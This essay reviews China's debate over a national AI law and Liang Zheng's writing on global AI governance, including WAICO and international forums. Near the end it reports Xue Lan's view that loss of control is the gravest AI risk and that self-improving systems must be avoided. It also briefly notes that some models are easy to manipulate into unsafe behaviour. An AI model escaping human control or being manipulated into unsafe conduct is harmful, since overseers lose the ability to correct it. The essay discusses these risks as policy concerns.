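In early November 2026, China still had no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin (2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had just promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. Three days after that promise, the Standing Committee closed a session in which it adopted laws on subjects including corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's November *Roundup* (2026).

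The State Council's 2026 plan was to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. The Standing Committee's plan for the same year is less urgent and provides for research and drafting, with deliberation to follow if circumstances allow. Legal Daily (2026) quotes both plans in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议*, an interview with two legal scholars.

One of them, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, favours rules for particular sectors first and a single law later. Zhi argues that uses of AI vary too much for an early general law to be precise, and that legislators should first learn from courts and local experiments. Zhi would eventually move algorithm filing and security assessments from departmental rules into higher-ranking law.

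The low rank of the current rules already affects copyright cases. Zeng Lin, a lawyer whom Zhong interviewed, explains that courts can use the Interim Measures in reasoning about a developer's duty of care, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding copyright ownership or infringement. An AI statute could settle such questions, but an amendment to the Copyright Law could too, so this only partly supports the case for a separate statute.

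Others want the statute sooner. Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, called in September 2026 for faster work on a basic AI law. Li is concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as generate content. In *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, Chen (2026) reports that Li wants rules on agents' identity, authorisation and records, and closer links between law, technical standards and the courts. Yu Fei of China University of Political Science and Law argues that scattered rules and inconsistent standards raise companies' costs. At a symposium covered by Beijing News in *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026), Yu said that principles such as fairness and safety must become testable standards.

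Scholars also disagree about how such a law should classify AI. Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中国人工智能立法*, objects to starting from a list of risks. Sun distinguishes what a system can do from how well it can reason, explain itself and correct its mistakes, and wants the law to match both to the task. An opaque but capable model may be acceptable in a game but not in a courtroom. This improves on a label that depends only on the field of use. But the regulator still has to know the task, and Zeng, Liang and Zhang think nobody can list a general-purpose model's tasks in advance.

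China keeps adding narrower rules. Lawmakers added provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. In August 2026 they reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's August *Roundup* (2026) reports. Regulators have also written interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, which Fu, Chang and Su (2026), in *智能之治*, cite as an example of graded supervision. On 26 November the National Data Administration invited public comment on draft opinions about data rules for AI, according to Sina's *国家数据局* (2026). Several cities and provinces are working on local AI laws, which the magazine Outlook, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), describes as exploratory steps toward later safety rules.

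The 2024 article is still the clearest evidence of Liang's position on a statute. With Zeng and Zhang, Liang asked for faster legislation, mainly so that firm law would back standards and codes. They also wanted soft rules to mature before legislators adopted them, which puts them somewhere between Li's urgency and Zhi's patience. They didn't draft a law or say which body should enforce it. The article came out two years before the 2026 plans, so it doesn't show whether Liang supports the law the government is now preparing.

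## International forums and the case for inclusive global governance

The route Liang proposed for China, from voluntary code to statute, has no direct international equivalent because there is no world legislature. Liang's work on global governance is mostly about which countries take part in negotiations and what poorer countries gain from them. It consists of interviews, newspaper articles and speeches, often for Chinese state media, and much of it explains government proposals.

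### Arms control and climate change

In the March 2024 interview with CGTN, Liang accused the United States and some other Western countries of shutting others out of AI development in the name of "so-called security and value", and warned that this could fragment international governance. Liang said Cold War rivals had managed to agree on some nuclear arms control and asked why countries couldn't do the same for the possible threats of AI.

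The comparison shows that rivals can reach agreements, but it is a weak argument against exclusion, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 while Western governments were still restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Each side could also check compliance by counting the other's launchers by satellite. An AI model is a file that a company can copy and hide, so an agreement on AI would need another way to check compliance, which Liang didn't suggest.

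Liang also compared AI to climate change, saying, "You can't solve this problem without China." Liang's reason was that China has so many users of digital tools that it may meet many problems first. That makes China's experience useful but not indispensable. A stronger reason is that Chinese companies build some of the most capable models, so a safety agreement without them would leave much of the danger unaddressed. Liang said Britain's AI Safety Summit must involve China. China had attended the first one, in November 2023, and signed its declaration.

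### Liang on China's official plans

In *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, published in *China Daily* in February 2025, Liang names three obstacles to global governance. First, Western countries have formed "exclusive circles" that keep others out of the discussion. Second, many countries in the Global South lack infrastructure, technical resources and trained people. Third, governments compete to influence global standards, which leaves the system fragmented.

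Liang proposes an adaptive framework because models are becoming more capable and autonomous faster than existing institutions can respond. The framework applies agile governance, meaning regulation designed for quick revision, to relations between states. Liang doesn't explain who would revise the rules or whether a country could refuse a revision. Agile governance is much harder to carry out internationally, because a ministry can amend its own rule but a treaty amendment usually needs the consent of the states it binds.

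The rest of the article mostly explains official positions. The Chinese government had already objected to exclusive groups in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Liang's support for a mechanism within the UN also matches the position of the foreign ministry, which calls the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance.

Liang is also much kinder to China here than in his academic work. The article credits China with a "robust legal framework" and high technical standards, eight months after Zeng, Liang and Zhang listed four weaknesses in how Chinese law and standards fit together. Liang's complaint about countries competing over standards applies to China too, since Wang and Liang had described how Chinese ministries began pushing domestic technology into international standards after 2000.

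The next official text was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference in Shanghai released on 26 July 2025. It has six principles and 13 actions, on subjects from digital infrastructure to AI's energy and water use. Liang's (2025) Xinhua column, *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, mostly summarises and praises these, but adds a comparison with the AI plan that the White House had issued three days earlier. Liang counts 20 uses of "global" and 16 of "international" in the Chinese plan, then quotes passages from the American plan on export controls and on rivals "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

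Word counts are poor evidence of what a government will do. The two documents also had different purposes, since the American one was a national strategy and the Chinese one was written for an international audience. China's domestic AI plans would make a fairer comparison.

Liang's most critical remark in the column is that the international consensus on AI is "fragile, weakly binding, and uneven in implementation". The institute shared this view. At a forum that Liang moderated the day after the plan came out, Xue Lan presented a report that listed fragile consensus, weak enforcement and uneven execution among the obstacles, according to I-AIIG's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025). Liang thinks the Action Plan turns shared values into shared actions, but mentions no deadline, budget or means of enforcement in it, so on this description the plan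 is weakly binding too.

In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative in New York. "AI+" is China's name for applying AI across the economy and public services. In China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025), Liang summarized the initiative's priorities, which are public well-being, technological progress, industry, culture and talent. Liang added that many AI systems learn mainly from English-language data and so represent other cultures poorly, and that past industrial revolutions succeeded through the widespread adoption of new technologies as well as their invention.

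The point about adoption is probably Liang's best argument for the Global South. A country that can't afford to train a large model can still use one in its clinics and schools if the model works in the local language. Xue's interviewer recounts in Pekingnology (2026) that an Ethiopian representative at the 2026 World AI Conference made this case for Chinese AI because it supports Amharic. Liang calls the initiative a public good and doesn't mention what China gains. Xue is franker and expects Chinese companies to grow abroad by deploying AI systems and building infrastructure.

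Liang returned to the theme in *Embrace the AI era* (2025), a CGTN television discussion about China's broader Global Governance Initiative. Liang said the initiative could help build a system that was "not about winners or losers", according to CGTN's *Expert*. Liang supported the initiative's aims but didn't propose a way to settle disputes when countries' interests diverge.

### Forums, open source and Europe

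| Date | Event | Host | Liang's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2025 | Forum at the World AI Conference, Shanghai | I-AIIG | Moderator |
| 30 September 2025 | Television discussion | CGTN | Panellist |
| 17 April 2026 | Online conference on AI and China's global influence | IBEI, a Barcelona institute of international studies, and I-AIIG | Keynote speaker |
| 18 June 2026 | Online lecture on digital testimonies of mass violence | I-AIIG | Moderator |
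| 18 July 2026 | Forum at the World AI Conference, Shanghai | I-AIIG and partners | Presenter and roundtable moderator |
| 5 August 2026 | AI ethics lectures for more than 300 competitors | Probably the International Olympiad in AI | Lecturer |

I-AIIG hosted or co-hosted four of these six events, so they are better evidence of Liang's work as an organizer than of foreign interest in Liang's views.

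Liang said most about open source and Europe at the April conference. He argued that open-source development can promote inclusive innovation but requires stronger governance capacities, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). Anyone can download an open model and change it, and the developer can't recall the copies, so much of the responsibility for safe use falls on the country where people run the model. Liang said in February 2025 that many of the countries that would gain most from free models lack technical resources and talent. Open source therefore improves these countries' access to AI but makes their shortage of regulators more serious.

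I-AIIG has since tried to measure that shortage. Its draft World AI Capacity Index, which Xue presented in July 2026, covers 92 countries. The index shows that AI development is outpacing governance in many of them and that participation in international standards is uneven, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

Liang said that China and Europe complement each other in autonomous driving and healthcare, and called for more dialogue on standards. These are sensible places to start because both fields already rely on safety testing. If Chinese and European regulators accepted the same tests, manufacturers wouldn't have to prove a product's safety twice. Some certification is already cross-border. *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (China Economic Net, 2026) reports that the Swiss company SGS certified Huawei in March 2026 under an international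 standard for managing AI. But that standard covers how a company manages AI, and it is much harder to agree on whether a particular car or diagnostic system is safe enough to sell.

Liang also spoke in 2026 in support of a global governance initiative drafted by 16 Chinese organisations, including the Chinese Association for AI. The China Science and Technology Policy Research Association organised its release. The text calls for security, fairness, balanced development and exchange between countries. Liang said governance was falling behind the technology, the gap in capability between countries was widening, and consensus was hard to build. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* doesn't name Liang as an author of the text, and it mistakenly calls Liang the director of I-AIIG.

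The initiative describes science associations as professional, neutral bodies that can help write evidence-based rules. Two years earlier, Zeng, Liang and Zhang had called China's standards organisations "semi-governmental". The associations behind the initiative may be more independent, but the claim that they are neutral also needs evidence.

The August lectures grew out of the UNESCO-Uzbekistan Beruniy Prize for research on AI ethics. Tsinghua University describes I-AIIG as the institutional winner of the first prize, which Xue accepted in Samarkand in November 2025 with Liang present. But ACDF, the Uzbek culture foundation, lists Xue, Liang and fellow vice dean Xiao Qian as the laureates. The safest reading is that the prize recognizes the institute's work.

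Liang gave the lectures with another laureate, the Brazilian professor Virgílio Almeida, according to I-AIIG. They probably spoke at the International Olympiad in AI in Astana, because IOAI (2026) had planned an ethics lecture there that week and was working with the prize's laureates. In June Liang had moderated a lecture by two other laureates, Susan Perry and Claudia Roda, who proposed ethical rules for protecting recorded testimonies from tampering and voice cloning (I-AIIG (2026)).

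I-AIIG also held events alongside UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in September, but it is unclear whether Liang took part. Liang has no known formal post in a UN body or international standards organisation, whereas Xue sits on the UN's committee of experts on public administration.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. WAICO is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

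Eight more countries joined WAICO soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China. SESEC describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups.

WAICO has three priorities. It will help developing countries gain skills and access to AI, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. Around the launch, China promised 5,000 training places over five years and new cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN. It also promised to deploy an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries.

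These are mostly services, and the organisation's regulatory role is much less clear. Xinhua reports that joining won't place "unnecessary" constraints on a member's AI development or stop it from cooperating with others. That makes membership attractive, but it also gives governments little reason to expect WAICO to restrain a dangerous project.

Liang has made no known comment on WAICO. Two days after the signing, Liang moderated a roundtable on how China can contribute to global AI governance. One panellist, Zhang Jian of Tsinghua, said that "sustainable AI" was among WAICO's core objectives. Liang had praised the same idea in the Action Plan a year earlier, so there is some continuity between the plan and the organisation, but this is not enough evidence to count Liang among WAICO's public advocates.

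### Influence without binding rules

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, sees WAICO as part of a Chinese effort to build parallel institutions. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Caster argues that WAICO can be effective without replacing existing bodies. It can train officials, set technical standards and build networks, and its members can then promote Chinese approaches in more influential forums. Caster fears that this will make state control of information more acceptable and weaken rules based on human rights.

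Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, finds WAICO vague. Little is known about its funding or how it will function, and so far it looks to Blablová like a grouping of projects that China was already running with individual countries. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and AI models than through documents.

Liang's own research helps to explain how WAICO could spread China's rules even though it is too vague to bind anyone. Zeng, Liang and Zhang argued that soft law can prepare the way for hard law. An official who trains in Shanghai and later drafts a country's first AI law might well start from the Chinese rules, though no treaty requires it. This is still a prediction, because WAICO has barely begun work. Governments may also borrow selectively, as Zhu Xufeng, dean of Liang's school at Tsinghua, expects.

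The best reply to the critics is that leaving China out would also be dangerous. Chinese open models are spreading internationally because they are cheap and permissively licensed, and rules that Western governments write among themselves wouldn't bind the models' developers. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing, people far beyond its membership would benefit.

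But this reply supports forums that include both China and its rivals, and WAICO isn't yet one of them. SESEC's list of 37 members includes neither the United States nor any EU country. Any state may join, which counts against the charge that WAICO is a closed bloc, but open membership doesn't prevent fragmentation if half the major powers stay outside. Direct talks are closer to the arms control that Liang had in mind. According to Pekingnology, Washington and Beijing were preparing in the summer of 2026 for talks on AI safety in mid-September.

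Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad, argues in Asia Times (2026) that WAICO is fairly conventional great-power diplomacy, but that developing countries should engage with it because they have had few chances to help write the rules. Qazi would judge it by whether the promised training and technology arrive. That is a fair test of Liang's case for access. Testing the case for safety would also require checking whether any member changes or stops a risky project because of WAICO.

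### Liang and Xue on catastrophic risk

Xue has recently spoken more directly than Liang about catastrophe. In the interview that Pekingnology translated in 2026, Xue called loss of control the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk, ahead of misuse and social disruption. Xue said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems and that a stage at which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers "must be avoided". In May 2026 Xue had joined a discussion on Capitol Hill about the risks of advanced AI, at the invitation of US senator Bernie Sanders.

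Liang has expressed similar fears. In the 2024 interview Liang warned of "uncontrollable risk", and in February 2025 wrote that AI could outpace regulation, with "catastrophic consequences". By August 2025, however, Liang was writing that the ultimate goal of AI governance is development, and the September interview was almost entirely about access and use. In April 2026 Liang spoke of balancing development with risk prevention.

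Some of this difference may come from the occasion. Liang's 2025 pieces explained Chinese development initiatives, whereas Xue was answering questions about AI's risks and its challenge to human agency, although Xue brought up self-improvement unprompted. Xue also talks a good deal about development. *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) compares AI to the early car, which changed society only after governments built roads and introduced driving licences and traffic laws. This is close to Liang's argument about adoption.

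The clearest difference is that Xue has said AI companies must avoid self-improving systems, while Liang, in his international writing, calls for cooperation on dangerous AI without saying where its development should stop. Liang may well agree with Xue, but hasn't said so in these articles and interviews.
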